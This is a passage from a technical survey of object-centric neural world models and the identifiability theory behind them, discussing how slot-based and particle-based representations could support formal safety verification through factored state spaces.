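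Marwitz and colleagues prove that Foreplan's running time is polynomial in n, the number of objects, but exponential in both c, the number of groups of properties that Foreplan can count separately, and w, the number of properties in the largest group. With w yes-or-no properties in a group, there are 2ʷ types of object, so the number of possible counts grows as n to the power 2ʷ − 1: n for one property, n³ for two and n⁷ for three.

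The experiments compare Foreplan with an exact method called symbolic value iteration and with the approximate linear programming of Guestrin and colleagues. Foreplan also has a faster, approximate version. The table lists the largest problem each method solved within the time limit.

| Problem and time limit | Symbolic value iteration | Approximate linear programming | Foreplan | Approximate Foreplan |
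|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens in the epidemic, 2 hours | 10 | 15 | 20 | 191 |
| Computers in a fully connected network, 2 hours | 11 | 12 | 64 | 94 |
| Boxes and trains in a delivery problem, 15 hours | 2 | 9 | 9 | 30 |

With ten citizens, Foreplan was 91 times faster than symbolic value iteration, and with eleven computers it was more than 44,000 times faster. With nine boxes and trains, it was only about three times faster than approximate linear programming.

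Exact Foreplan handled only 20 citizens, even though they produce just 882 states, because it creates a constraint for each combination of state and action. That makes about 74,000 constraints, each with a sum over the possible next states, so the computation can grow steeply even though its growth is polynomial.

Approximate Foreplan handles much larger problems, but it sometimes picks the wrong action. With two to ten citizens, at most 2.98 per cent of its choices differed from the best ones. That may be good enough for planning, but a safety proof would also need a limit on the harm the wrong choices could do.

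### Rules about a single object

A rule such as "disc D must stay on the table" involves only one variable. To check it one step ahead, a verifier needs D's parents, and each further step adds the parents of the variables already included. The verifier can delete everything except D and these ancestors from the model without changing the answer.

How quickly the set of ancestors grows depends on the graph. Suppose eight discs, each with 50 possible cells, form a chain like the one Soudjani and colleagues studied, so that each disc's next cell depends on its own position and that of the disc before it.

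| Steps ahead | Ancestors of disc 8 | Joint states | Ancestors of disc 3 | Joint states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 and 8 | 2,500 | 2 and 3 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 6 to 8 | 125,000 | 1 to 3 | 125,000 |
| 4 | 4 to 8 | 312.5 million | 1 to 3 | 125,000 |
| 7 or more | 1 to 8 | 3.9 × 10¹³ | 1 to 3 | 125,000 |

Disc 3 never has more than three ancestors, because discs 4 to 8 cannot affect it. A verifier could check a rule about disc 3 over any number of steps, and adding discs to the end of the chain would add no computation. For disc 8, this advantage disappears after seven steps.

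Influence often runs in both directions. In another example by Soudjani and colleagues, springs join a row of masses, and each mass pulls on both of its neighbours. If a mass depends on its two neighbours at every step, its ancestors after h steps include up to 2h + 1 masses. In a row of eight, a rule about the third mass would involve all the others after five steps.

Each prediction the model makes is one step, so a world model that predicts 30 video frames per second takes 150 steps to cover five seconds. If every object in the scene can influence every other through some chain of contacts, a check over that many steps will probably have to include them all. The verifier may be able to leave some out if it only has to cover certain starting positions and can prove that some objects are too far apart to influence each other in that time.

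A verifier can sometimes split a rule about all the objects into rules about single objects. If each of four discs has at most a 0.001 probability of going over the edge, the probability that any of them does is at most 0.004, even if the discs affect each other. For the chain of eight discs over two steps, this would replace one check of 3.9 × 10¹³ joint states with eight checks of at most 125,000 each. The resulting bound is looser because adding the probabilities counts some accidents more than once.

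Factoring helps most when a system's parts never interact. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) describes decision processes that divide into smaller parallel ones, where each action changes the state of every part and the whole is the product of the parts. The planar robot that Nazeri and colleagues tested is an example. Its movement along one axis doesn't affect its movement along the other, and each axis has its own control input. A verifier could check that the robot stays within its boundaries by examining the two halves separately, each with only 900 states. But the robot's goal was to bring both coordinates into the target range at the same moment, and an exact check of that has to consider the halves together, as with the discs on the tilting table.

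Even when the parts interact, compositional methods may avoid the joint state space. They build a separate abstraction for each part and then combine the guarantees. Nazeri and colleagues contrast these methods with factored abstractions like their own, which keep the joint state space and only describe its transitions more compactly. Combining the guarantees requires some condition on how the parts are connected. A small-gain condition, for example, roughly requires any disturbance that passes around a loop of parts to come back weaker than it started.

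### What a learned model would have to provide

A verifier can benefit from sparse dependence only if it can identify which variables have no influence on each other. The sum-product algorithm saves work only where an influence is exactly zero, but a neural network in which every slot receives information from every other may give even distant objects a tiny effect on each other.

The verifier could delete a weak link between two variables and add the resulting error to the bound. In the chain of Soudjani and colleagues, this error is at most the link's weight times the length of the parent's range times the number of steps. To keep it below 0.01 over ten steps, the weight would have to be less than 0.0005, whereas a real link in their example has a weight of 12.1. The model would also need independent noise for each slot, or for small groups of slots, and proven Lipschitz constants. Measuring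 a network's sensitivity on test data doesn't prove such a constant, because the network may be more sensitive between the test points.

Counting requires the model to apply the same transition rule to every object, regardless of which slot describes it. The verifier must include any lasting difference between objects, such as mass, in the state it counts, which increases the number of types. The controller must be symmetric too. A controller that always moves the disc in slot 1 first would break the symmetry even if the discs were identical.

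To check a rule about one object, the model must come with a complete list of that object's ancestors over the whole period of the check. Listing extra objects only slows the check, but omitting an ancestor can make it unsound, because that ancestor might, for example, knock the object off a table.

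## How do neural world models learn objects and predict them?

Most object-centric world models have an encoder that turns each image into slots and a dynamics module that predicts the next slots. The encoder usually learns without object labels. It is trained to reconstruct its input from the slots, and its design makes it easy to do this by describing each object in a separate slot.

### Slot Attention

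Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced the algorithm that slot-based world models still used in 2026. A convolutional network first turns the image into N feature vectors, each describing one region and its position. Slot Attention then sorts these features into K slots:

1. It draws K starting slots at random from a single Gaussian distribution, whose mean and spread come from training.
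2. It scores every feature xᵢ against every slot sⱼ, using Mᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ)·q(sⱼ)/√D. Here k and q are learned linear maps into D dimensions.
3. It divides each feature among the slots, giving slot j the share aᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ), where the sum runs over all slots.
4. For each slot it computes a weighted mean of the features, uⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢⱼ v(xᵢ) / Σᵢ aᵢⱼ, where v is a third linear map.
5. It combines uⱼ with the old slot in a gated recurrent unit, a small network that controls how much of the old content survives. A second small network then refines the result.
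6. It repeats steps 2 to 5, usually for three passes in total.

Suppose a feature on disc B has scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0 against four slots. Its shares are then 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04. If the first score rises, the other three shares fall, which is why researchers say that the slots compete. Because each feature's shares sum to one, Slot Attention divides every part of the image among the slots. In ordinary attention, each slot's weights over the features would sum to one instead, so all four slots could concentrate on disc B and ignore disc C.

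At first the slots differ only by chance. A slot that happens to match object B slightly better gets more of B's features, which makes it more like B, so it gets an even larger share on the next pass. Locatello and colleagues found that slots still mixed parts of several objects after the first pass but matched single objects after the second.

During training, a decoder turns each slot separately into a colour image and a mask. The masks determine how much each slot contributes to each pixel, and the reconstruction is the sum of the colour images weighted by their masks. Training minimizes the mean squared difference between the reconstruction and the original image.

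### What favours one object per slot

Competition between slots favours a division into objects, and so does the decoder, which has to draw each slot's part of the image separately. All slots share the same weights, so a network that has learned to describe and draw one disc can do the same for the other three.

None of this forces a slot to hold exactly one object. The loss depends only on the finished image, so if one slot describes both A and B and the decoder draws them correctly, the error is no higher than with two slots. A slot often has plenty of room for both, since it may contain 128 numbers and a disc's position takes only two.

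Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that the slots' specialization is implicit and depends entirely on the training task. In one of their five training runs on a dataset of Tetris-like shapes, the model cut the images into stripes. That run was easy to spot because its reconstruction error was much higher. A slot that merges two objects might not raise the error as noticeably, so researchers also score the masks against the objects' true outlines.

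The shared weights also allow the number of slots to change after training. Locatello and colleagues trained a model with seven slots on scenes of up to six objects, then tested it with eleven slots on scenes of up to ten. The model still separated the objects well.

### From pixels to features, and from images to video

Reconstructing pixels works best in simple scenes. Locatello and colleagues expected their method to struggle with complicated backgrounds and textures. Kipf, van der Pol and Welling (2019), in *Contrastive Learning of Structured World Models*, point out that a pixel loss can also lead a model to ignore something small but important, such as a bullet in an Atari game. A detailed background covers far more pixels, so it affects the error more.

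DINOSAUR, a 2023 system by Seitzer and colleagues, reconstructs the features of a pretrained vision network instead of pixels. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *Slot-JEPA* that this showed object-like slots can emerge in real images. Pretrained features tend to be similar across an object even where its colours vary, so a slot can describe those features compactly. But two discs of the same kind may also have similar features, which could make them harder to separate.

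Models meant for real scenes now commonly reconstruct features, and many use DINOv2, a vision network trained on unlabeled images. Some recent models for simulated scenes still reconstruct pixels.

SAVi, a 2022 video system by Kipf and others, starts each frame from the previous frame's slots, so a slot that described object B in one frame will probably describe it in the next. Two slots can still swap objects, but this makes it less likely.

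*Slot-MPC* (Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke, 2026) uses SAVi in a planner that compares predicted slots with slots from an image of the goal. Slot 1 in the prediction may describe the same object as slot 3 in the goal image, so the planner first finds the pairing with the smallest total distance. This method is enough for planning, but a verifier that tracks disc A over many steps would need a guarantee that the pairing is right every time.

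### Particles with a position

*Latent Particle World Models* (Daniel, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses particles instead of slots. A particle has separate entries for different properties, whereas nothing marks which of a slot's numbers describe an object's position. Each particle has two numbers for its position in the image, two for the size of its bounding box, one for transparency and one for depth, which determines which particles appear in front of others. It also has a vector that describes the appearance of the area around it. One extra particle represents the background.

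The decoder draws a small picture for each particle and places it at the particle's position. Changing a particle's position entries therefore moves its picture, so those entries have a fixed meaning. A rule about the edge of the table could refer to the entries directly, although someone would still have to convert image positions into centimetres and check that the particle sits on the disc.

Earlier particle models tracked objects from frame to frame. In the new model, each particle belongs to one patch of the image and can move only within a region around it, so the encoder needs no tracking and can process all frames in parallel. But if the arm pushes a disc across the whole table, different particles may represent the disc along the way. The state is therefore factored partly by object and partly by place.

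The model also handles videos with no record of the actions taken. During training, one part of the network compares consecutive frames and infers a latent action for each particle. Each latent action is a list of seven numbers that helps explain how the particle changed. Another part learns to predict the distribution of these latent actions from the past alone. To generate a video, the model samples latent actions from that distribution.

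Earlier models often used one latent action for the whole scene, which makes it hard to represent objects that move independently. Separate latent actions for each particle seem closer to the independent noise that many verification methods require. However, the dynamics module passes information between particles as it applies these actions, so a random draw for one particle can affect the others.

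Daniel and colleagues compared their particle model with a model of the same size that divides each image into fixed patches. On robot videos with language instructions, the particle model scored 47.78 and the patch model 146.85 on a standard measure of how much generated videos differ from real ones. On another set of robot videos, without instructions, the two models were almost equal. The particle model still needs scenes with little camera movement and recurring situations, such as those in robotics or video games.

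### Predicting the next slots

C-SWM, the 2019 model by Kipf and colleagues, predicts slots with a graph neural network. For each ordered pair of slots, a network f_edge computes a message from slot i to slot j:

eᵢⱼ = f_edge(zᵢ, zⱼ)

A second network, f_node, then computes the change in slot j:

Δzⱼ = f_node(zⱼ, aⱼ, Σᵢ eᵢⱼ), summing over all i other than j.

Here aⱼ is the part of the action that applies to object j. If the arm pushes A, only A's update receives the action directly, and the action affects the other discs later, through A's movement. The model uses the same two networks for all pairs and all slots.

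C-SWM learns by making its predicted slots match the slots that its encoder computes from the next image, without reconstructing the image. Alone, this would allow a useless solution in which the encoder gives every image the same slots and every prediction is perfect. The loss therefore also pushes the slots of unrelated images at least a fixed distance apart.

In one test, Kipf and colleagues used grid worlds with about 6.4 million states, roughly as many as the four discs have. The training data contained about 100,000 steps, so the model saw less than 2 per cent of the states. They scored a prediction ten steps ahead by checking whether it was closer to the true outcome than to any of a set of other states.

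| Model | Correct after 10 steps, flat shapes | Correct after 10 steps, 3D blocks |
|---|---|---|
| C-SWM | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Without messages between slots | 89.7% | 86.0% |
| Without separate slots | 24.1% | 65.8% |

Separate slots clearly helped the model handle arrangements it hadn't seen. The advantage was less consistent in Atari games, and in Pong a single slot worked better than three or five. Kipf and colleagues note that their design doesn't enforce separation, since a model could store identical information in every slot and make no use of the messages between slots.

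The original C-SWM encoder cannot tell identical objects apart. *Slot Structured World Models* (2024) replaces it with a pretrained Slot Attention encoder and keeps the graph network. Recent models mostly use transformers instead of graph networks. SlotFormer (2023), for example, predicts the next slots from those of several past frames and feeds its predictions back in as input.

In a standard transformer, each slot receives a weighted average of information from all the slots. The weights come from comparing pairs of slots, much as in Slot Attention, and they sum to one. Adding disc C therefore changes A's weight in B's average, even if C is at the other end of the table. The weights also never reach exactly zero, so every slot stays connected to every other. By contrast, the message from A to B in C-SWM depends only on A and B.

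Spieler and colleagues use a transformer of this kind for robot planning and train it to predict both the next slots and the next image. The model adds the same encoding of the robot's action to every slot, so, unlike C-SWM, it has to learn which objects the action affects.

The slot-based model describes a scene with four slots of 128 numbers each, 512 in total. DINO-WM, a world model that represents a scene as 196 image patches with 384 numbers each, uses 75,264. On one set of tasks, a planning step took 144 seconds with DINO-WM and 4.2 seconds with the slot-based model, both using planners that sample many possible action sequences. A planner that improves a single sequence by gradient descent reduced the slot-based model's time to 0.42 seconds.

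### Hiding an object's past

Collisions are rare in many videos, so a model can often predict well by assuming that each object will continue as before. *Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) discourages reliance on this assumption by hiding some objects' past during training. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts learned representations instead of pixels.

Suppose a short training video shows object A hitting object B. Causal-JEPA hides B's slot in every past frame except the first, which it keeps to identify the object for the transformer to fill in. The transformer must recover B's hidden slots and predict all the future slots. It can't copy B's recent movement, so it has to use what A did. After training, the model receives all the past slots.

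Nam and colleagues tested this on CLEVRER, a set of videos of colliding objects with questions about them. Some questions are counterfactual, such as what would have happened if one object had been absent. With one encoder, hiding four of the seven slots raised the share of counterfactual questions answered correctly from 47.7 to 68.8 per cent. With another, hiding two slots raised it from 41.1 to 60.2 per cent, but hiding four lowered it to 34.1 per cent. The best number of slots to hide therefore depends on the encoder.

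The method also helped in Push-T, a simulated task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position. All the models in this comparison start from features produced by the same family of pretrained networks.

| World model | Numbers describing each frame | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, with image patches | 75,264 | 91.3% |
| DINO-WM's predictor, with slots | 768 | 60.7% |
| Causal-JEPA without hidden past | 768 | 76.0% |
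| Causal-JEPA | 768 | 88.7% |

DINO-WM's predictor performed much worse with slots than with patches, but Causal-JEPA recovered most of the lost performance through masking and a different predictor. It also planned more than eight times as fast as the patch-based model, taking 673 seconds for 50 attempts instead of 5,763.

In Causal-JEPA, Nam and colleagues define an object's influence neighbourhood as a smallest set of other variables that is enough to predict its hidden state. They don't claim that this set gives the true causes of the object's movement, and it is different from the set of parents that a verifier needs. If C always moved alongside B in the training videos, C could help to predict B without ever touching it. A true cause could also be missing from the set if other variables carried the same information. *Do-JEPA* (2026) re-implements Causal-JEPA on the same slots and moves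 from masking to interventions, but it doesn't recover a causal graph from pixels either.

### Fixed slots and moving masks

Most of these models update the whole content of every slot at each step. Slot-JEPA, which Wen and colleagues released in October 2026, separates what is in the scene from where it is. It computes slots from reference frames and keeps them fixed throughout a planning task. Only the masks, which show where each slot's content appears in the image, change from frame to frame.

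The model approximates the feature vector of patch n at time t as

Σₖ mₜₖₙ sₖ,

where sₖ is the content of slot k and mₜₖₙ is its share of that patch. For T frames with N patches of D numbers each, the original features contain T·N·D numbers. The slots and masks contain only K·D + T·K·N, because the model stores the contents once. With 16 slots, this is about 2.5 per cent of the original size.

The fixed contents also make objects easier to follow. Slot 5, for example, has the same content in the current frame, the prediction and the goal image, so the planner doesn't have to match slots. But Wen and colleagues warn that a slot may cover several objects, part of an object or some of the background. If one slot covers two identical discs, following that slot doesn't show which disc is which.

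The dynamics module predicts the next masks in two branches. One processes each slot separately to model its own movement. The other uses features and masks from the whole scene to model interactions, and passes its result to every slot. Any slot's next mask can therefore depend on all the other slots.

The predictor also uses earlier transitions from the same environment. It samples these from a memory, mostly those whose masks and robot state resemble the current situation. Two identical scenes can therefore lead to different predictions if the memories or the samples differ. A verifier would have to hold the sampled transitions fixed, treat them as part of the state, or allow for every set the model might select.

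To choose actions, the planner measures how far the predicted masks are from those of the goal. Slot-JEPA includes in this measure a term that increases with the distance each mask must move to reach its target. Comparing the masks only patch by patch would give a disc 20 cm from its goal the same error as one 60 cm away, as long as neither overlapped the goal.

On simulated robot-arm tasks, Slot-JEPA succeeded in 93 of 108 cases, while a planner based on image patches succeeded in 38, even though it received extra information about the target's true position. Giving the patch-based planner Slot-JEPA's type of predictor raised its successes to 63, so the predictor accounts for a large part of the improvement.

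### What grows with the number of slots

The number of values in a slot-based state grows linearly with the number of slots, while the number of learned weights stays the same. The number of calculations for pairs of slots grows quadratically. The following table assumes 128 values per slot and, for the last row, 50 possible cells per object.

| Quantity | Growth with K slots | 4 slots | 10 slots |
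|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | Constant | Same | Same |
| Numbers in the state | 128K | 512 | 1,280 |
| Messages between slots in C-SWM | K(K − 1) | 12 | 90 |
| Joint states for a verifier | 50ᴷ | 6,250,000 | About 10¹⁷ |

Quadratic growth is rarely a problem for a neural network with ten slots, since 90 messages are quick to compute. Kipf and colleagues suggest connecting each slot only to its nearest neighbours, which would make the growth linear, but they didn't test this. This change could also help a verifier by limiting the number of parents each slot has, if the verifier could determine which slots might become neighbours.

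C-SWM's network is small because it uses the same functions for every object. A verifier's transition tables would be no smaller, though, because these functions take input from all the slots. Sharing weights helps with the symmetry that counting methods require, since C-SWM treats two discs alike if their slots contain the same information and the action applies to both in the same way.

DreamerV3, a widely used world model, has the same kind of undivided recurrent state as the earlier Dreamer systems. Adding a fifth disc doesn't make this state longer or require more messages, but the same number of values then has to describe more objects.

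*Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) combines ideas from both designs. Like the Dreamer models since DreamerV2, its system uses discrete codes and learns to act in imagined trajectories. But it gives each slot its own code, made up of 16 variables with eight possible values each, and stores the fixed background separately. Nishimoto and Matsubara report that it outperforms leading agents on tasks with many objects. A single slot can still have 8¹⁶ (about 280 trillion) different codes, far more than the 50 cells that describe a disc on the table.

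Spieler and colleagues compared their slot-based planner with DreamerV3 on four simulated robot tasks. The two were about equal on pressing a button and pulling a lever. The slot-based planner did better at stacking blocks, succeeding 42 per cent of the time against DreamerV3's 30 per cent, and at fitting a square nut onto a peg, with 22 per cent against zero. Each figure comes from only 50 attempts, and the systems learned from different data. DreamerV3 practised with rewards, while the slot-based system learned from random movements and a few expert demonstrations.

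Much of the slot-based system's success came from a policy that imitated the demonstrations. Using that policy alone, without planning through the world model, the system succeeded in 36 per cent of the stacking attempts and 18 per cent of the attempts with the nut.

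## Under what conditions is a clean factorization guaranteed by theory?

A world model can predict perfectly and still mix its objects together. Suppose two discs slide along a line, at positions x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1. A network might store them as

u = x₁ + x₂ and v = x₁ − x₂.

This code loses no information, since x₁ = (u + v)/2 and x₂ = (u − v)/2, but u and v each depend on both discs.

Now suppose each disc moves by its own rule, whatever the other does, so that x₁ becomes f(x₁) and x₂ becomes g(x₂). In the original coordinates, each variable has only itself as a parent. In the mixed code, the next values are

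u′ = f((u + v)/2) + g((u − v)/2)

v′ = f((u + v)/2) − g((u − v)/2),

so in general both variables have two parents. If each rule squares the position, for example, then u′ = (u² + v²)/2 and v′ = uv. The mixing does no harm if both rules are linear with the same factor. When both positions halve, u and v simply halve too.

With 50 intervals per disc, the two separate transition tables have 2 × 50² = 5,000 entries. The ranges of u and v are twice as long, so each needs 100 intervals of the same width. Each variable also has two parents, so their tables have 2 × 100³ = 2 million entries. Half the combinations of u and v never occur, but that still leaves about a million entries. A rule about one disc also becomes a rule about both variables. For example, "x₁ must stay below 0.9" becomes "u + v must stay below 1.8".

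More video wouldn't rule out this code. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) give the general argument in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*. If the codes that a decoder turns into images are scrambled in any invertible way, a second decoder that unscrambles them before applying the original decoder produces exactly the same images. No set of images can distinguish the two models, so a guarantee has to come from restricting either the decoder or the distribution of the codes. Assuming the objects are statistically independent is not enough if the decoder can be any nonlinear function.

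### One object per slot, in any code

Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, were the first to prove such a guarantee for objects. They assume that a scene contains K objects, each described by M numbers, and that an unknown function f turns these numbers into an image. An encoder then computes K slots from the image. Slot identifiability means that for every true object k there is exactly one slot j and an invertible function hₖ such that

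ẑⱼ = hₖ(zₖ) in every scene,

where zₖ is the true description of the object and ẑⱼ is the content of the slot. Both hₖ and its inverse must be differentiable.

The definition allows the slots to differ from the true objects only in their order and in the code each slot uses. For example, slot 3 could describe disc A by its distance and direction from a corner of the table. The sum-and-difference code doesn't meet the definition because u depends on both discs.

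A verifier needs slot identifiability to preserve the parents of each variable. If object k's next state depends only on objects k and i, the next content of k's slot depends only on those two objects' slots. The verifier could translate the two slots back into true descriptions, apply the true rule and translate the result into the slot's code, without using any other slot.

### Two assumptions about images

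The first assumption, compositionality, is that each pixel depends on at most one object. More exactly, if a small change in object A would alter a pixel, a small change in object B would not. The pixels that belong to A may differ from scene to scene, as they must if A moves.

This already excludes the sum-and-difference code. A pixel on the edge of disc 1 depends on x₁, which is (u + v)/2, so a decoder that starts from u and v has to use both to draw it.

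Compositionality doesn't prevent two discs from counting as one object, so Brady and colleagues add irreducibility, which means that no object splits into independent parts. They test this with the rank of a matrix of derivatives, which is the number of independent ways in which a group of pixels can change. An object is irreducible if, however someone divides its pixels into groups S₁ and S₂,

rank(S₁ and S₂ together) < rank(S₁) + rank(S₂).

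If a single disc can move in two directions, each half can change in two independent ways. The whole disc can also change in only two, which is less than 2 + 2, because its halves share the same information. Two separate discs can together change in four independent ways, so the pair has rank 4, which equals 2 + 2, and is reducible.

Under this definition, an object is roughly a set of pixels that move together or share a property such as colour. Brady and colleagues avoid defining objects by statistical independence, because a coffee cup's presence makes a table more likely, yet the cup is not part of the table. Objects may be correlated in any way, but every combination of their states must be possible.

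### Why the slots cannot mix

The theorem is that if f satisfies both assumptions, an encoder identifies the slots whenever it is differentiable and has a differentiable, compositional inverse (the decoder).

The proof works by counting how many numbers the slots would need. Suppose there are two discs, A and B, with two coordinates each, and a model with two slots of two numbers each. A single slot cannot draw both discs, because it would need four numbers. Now suppose slot 1 draws A and the left half of B, while slot 2 draws the right half of B. The position of half a disc determines the position of the whole disc, so slot 1 still needs four numbers and slot 2 needs another two. That makes six, but the model has only four. The decoder could make up for slot 1's shortage only by using information from slot 2, and then some pixels would depend on both slots. In general, irreducibility ensures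 that splitting an object between slots requires extra numbers.

The theorem requires the slots to contain exactly as many numbers as the true description of the scene, because the argument fails if they contain more. Current models with 128 numbers per slot don't meet this condition.

### Measuring how far a model departs from the ideal

To measure violations of compositionality, Brady and colleagues define the compositional contrast,

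C = Σₙ Σₖ<ⱼ ‖∂fₙ/∂zₖ‖ · ‖∂fₙ/∂zⱼ‖,

where n runs over the pixels, and k and j run over all pairs of slots. Each factor measures how strongly one slot affects the pixel. The contrast is zero only if no pixel depends on two slots. If a pixel changes at rate g as disc 1 moves, the sum-and-difference code gives it a rate of g/2 for each variable, so it adds g²/4 to the contrast. A second theorem states that if the average reconstruction error and the average contrast are both exactly zero, the encoder identifies the slots.

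Brady and colleagues first tested this on 180 small networks and artificial data with two, three or five objects. They scored each slot by how well a regression on it predicted its own object, minus how well it predicted any other object. A slot that explains 95 per cent of the variation in its own object and 30 per cent in another would score 0.65. Networks with low reconstruction error and low contrast scored high, while networks with high contrast did not.

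They then trained three object-centric models, including Slot Attention, on images of two to four simple shapes. None of these models optimizes the contrast directly, yet the slot scores tended to rise as the contrast and the reconstruction error fell. The slots had more dimensions than the theorem allows, and they contained some information about other objects. The decoders presumably did not use this information, so it did not affect the reconstructed images. A dynamics module that receives the whole slot could use it, which would give an object extra parents.

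Training a model to reduce the contrast directly takes a lot of computation. The contrast consists of derivatives, so gradient descent has to take derivatives of derivatives, which becomes impractical for large networks.

### Combinations that never appear in training

A verifier relies on the model in every joint state it explores, but a training set covers only a small part of the 6,250,000 joint states of four discs. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady et al., 2023) studies training data in which each object appears in all its possible states but not in all combinations with the others. For instance, two discs might each visit the whole table while always staying close together.

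Slot identifiability can still hold for the combinations in the training data if they form a convex set, meaning that every point on the straight line between two training combinations is also a training combination. To extend the guarantee to other combinations, the decoder and the encoder must each meet a further condition.

The decoder must be additive, which means that it draws each slot as a separate picture and adds the pictures up:

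f̂(ẑ) = φ₁(ẑ₁) + φ₂(ẑ₂) + … + φₖ(ẑₖ).

With an additive decoder, placing disc A beside an object it wasn't paired with in training cannot change how the disc is drawn. Wiedemer and colleagues prove that if an additive decoder is correct for the training combinations, it is correct for all combinations.

The encoder may still fail on those images, because it was not trained on them. Compositional consistency addresses this by adding a loss. Training swaps some slots between two images to form a new combination, decodes it into an image, and runs the encoder on that image. The loss is the distance between the slots given to the decoder and the slots the encoder returns. If this loss and the ordinary reconstruction error are both zero, and the assumptions about f hold, the whole model identifies the slots for every combination.

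Wiedemer and colleagues tried these conditions on Slot Attention, using images of two shapes that never overlapped. The standard decoder isn't additive, because each slot's mask depends on the other slots. They replaced these masks with independent ones, then added the consistency loss, and finally replaced the random starting slots with fixed ones. The scores are the share of the variation in the true objects that a regression could predict from the slots, with a maximum of 1.

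| Version of Slot Attention | Slots, familiar combinations | Slots, new combinations | Reconstruction, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Additive decoder | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Additive decoder and consistency loss | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, with fixed starting slots | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

All four versions look equally good on familiar combinations, so an ordinary test set would not distinguish them. The additive decoder alone had almost no effect, and most of the improvement in the slots came with the consistency loss. Even in scenes with only two objects on a black background, the best version falls short of the theorem's guarantee.

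### Letting objects affect the same pixel

Lachapelle and colleagues start from additivity alone, so two objects may both contribute to a pixel as long as their contributions are summed.

This condition is weaker, and it isn't enough on its own when the decoder is linear. If every pixel is a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂, it is also a weighted sum of u and v, so the sum-and-difference code also counts as additive. Lachapelle and colleagues therefore require the true image function to be sufficiently nonlinear. For two balls with two coordinates each, there are four first derivatives and six second derivatives that involve only one ball's coordinates. None of these ten derivatives, viewed as patterns across the pixels, may be a weighted sum of the others. A linear decoder fails this requirement because all its second derivatives are zero.

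The training arrangements must also be connected, meaning that a continuous path of training arrangements links any two of them. Otherwise slot 1 might describe disc A in one region and disc B in another.

In one experiment, two balls moved up and down, and the training images never showed both in the upper half. On a scale where 100 means perfect recovery of the balls' heights, the additive decoder scored 91.5 on the training arrangements and 89.5 on the missing ones. A non-additive decoder scored 70.6 and 73.7. When the balls moved in two dimensions, the additive decoder scored 92.2 and the non-additive one 53.9. Both decoders reconstructed the images with very little error, so reconstruction quality did not show which one had separated the balls.

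*Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) unites the two approaches. Its principle is that parts of the same object interact in more complex ways than parts of different objects do. The order of an interaction measures this complexity. In the table, a and b are numbers that describe two different objects.

| Highest order allowed between objects | What it permits | Possible value of a pixel | Earlier theorem |
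|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only one object affects the pixel | a² | Brady and colleagues, 2023 |
| 1 | Contributions that add up | a² + b³ | Lachapelle and colleagues |
| 2 | Simple products as well | a² + b³ + 0.5ab | None |

Suppose the interactions between objects have at most order n, and no object splits into two parts whose interactions are equally simple. Brady and colleagues prove, for n up to 2, that a model that respects the same limit separates the objects, and that under similar smoothness conditions this guarantee extends to new combinations of objects. They conjecture that the same holds for higher orders.

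The practical version is only approximate, because enforcing the conditions exactly is feasible only for very small problems. It uses a transformer decoder and adds two penalties, one for pixels that depend on several slots and one for unnecessary information in the slots. On images of up to six 3D shapes, a score for how cleanly the slots divided the pixels rose from 54.8 to 83.8 out of 100. Slot Attention with a decoder that renders each slot separately scored 95.3, but that decoder could not reproduce the reflections of one object in another.

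Instead of restricting the decoder, one can restrict the distribution of the codes. Kori, Locatello and colleagues (2024) do this in *Identifiable Object-Centric Representation Learning via Probabilistic Slot Attention*. Their version of Slot Attention requires the slots, taken over all images, to follow a mixture of simpler distributions. They prove that this identifies the slots up to a set of equivalent codes, and they test it on two-dimensional data and high-resolution images. Brady and colleagues (2024) point out that assumptions about the distribution don't by themselves guarantee anything about new combinations, because these lie outside the distribution.

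### Models that never draw an image

All the guarantees for new combinations work by restricting a decoder, but some world models, such as C-SWM, have only an encoder and no decoder. In *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) find that the restrictions an encoder would need for the same guarantee are far harder to impose.

In an additive decoder, every pixel's mixed second derivative with respect to two different slots is zero. If images contain many more numbers than the true description, the encoder that inverts this decoder has no such pattern, and its first and second derivatives at any given image can take almost any values. Brady and colleagues prove this for images with at least d³ numbers, where d is the length of the description. Four discs have eight coordinates and 8³ = 512, so a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels is far above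 the limit. The encoder's derivatives follow a pattern only in the directions in which real images can vary, and nobody knows those directions for combinations missing from the training data.

In tests on photorealistic synthetic images, encoders trained from scratch generally did poorly on new combinations and needed large-scale pretraining to improve. Models with a decoder improved without extra data, for example by using gradient descent to find the slots whose decoded image best matched the new image. Encoder-only models may still be able to separate objects, but no known practical restriction guarantees that they will.

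### Occlusion, shadows, reflections and jointed bodies

Seen from directly above, flat discs never cover each other, so the table comes close to the ideal scene. From a lower camera, A may hide part of B. A pixel on their border then depends on both discs, since moving either one can change which disc it shows. An additive decoder has a bigger problem, because it would add the two colours wherever the discs overlap. Lachapelle et al. and Wiedemer et al. both excluded such images from their experiments. A decoder whose masks compete for each pixel can draw occlusion correctly, but it is no longer additive. Objects with several parts are even harder. In tests from *Multi-Part Object Representations via Graph Structures and Co-Part Discovery* (2025), two existing models, including DINOSAUR, struggled to find the borders between overlapping objects, and two others failed to separate the objects.

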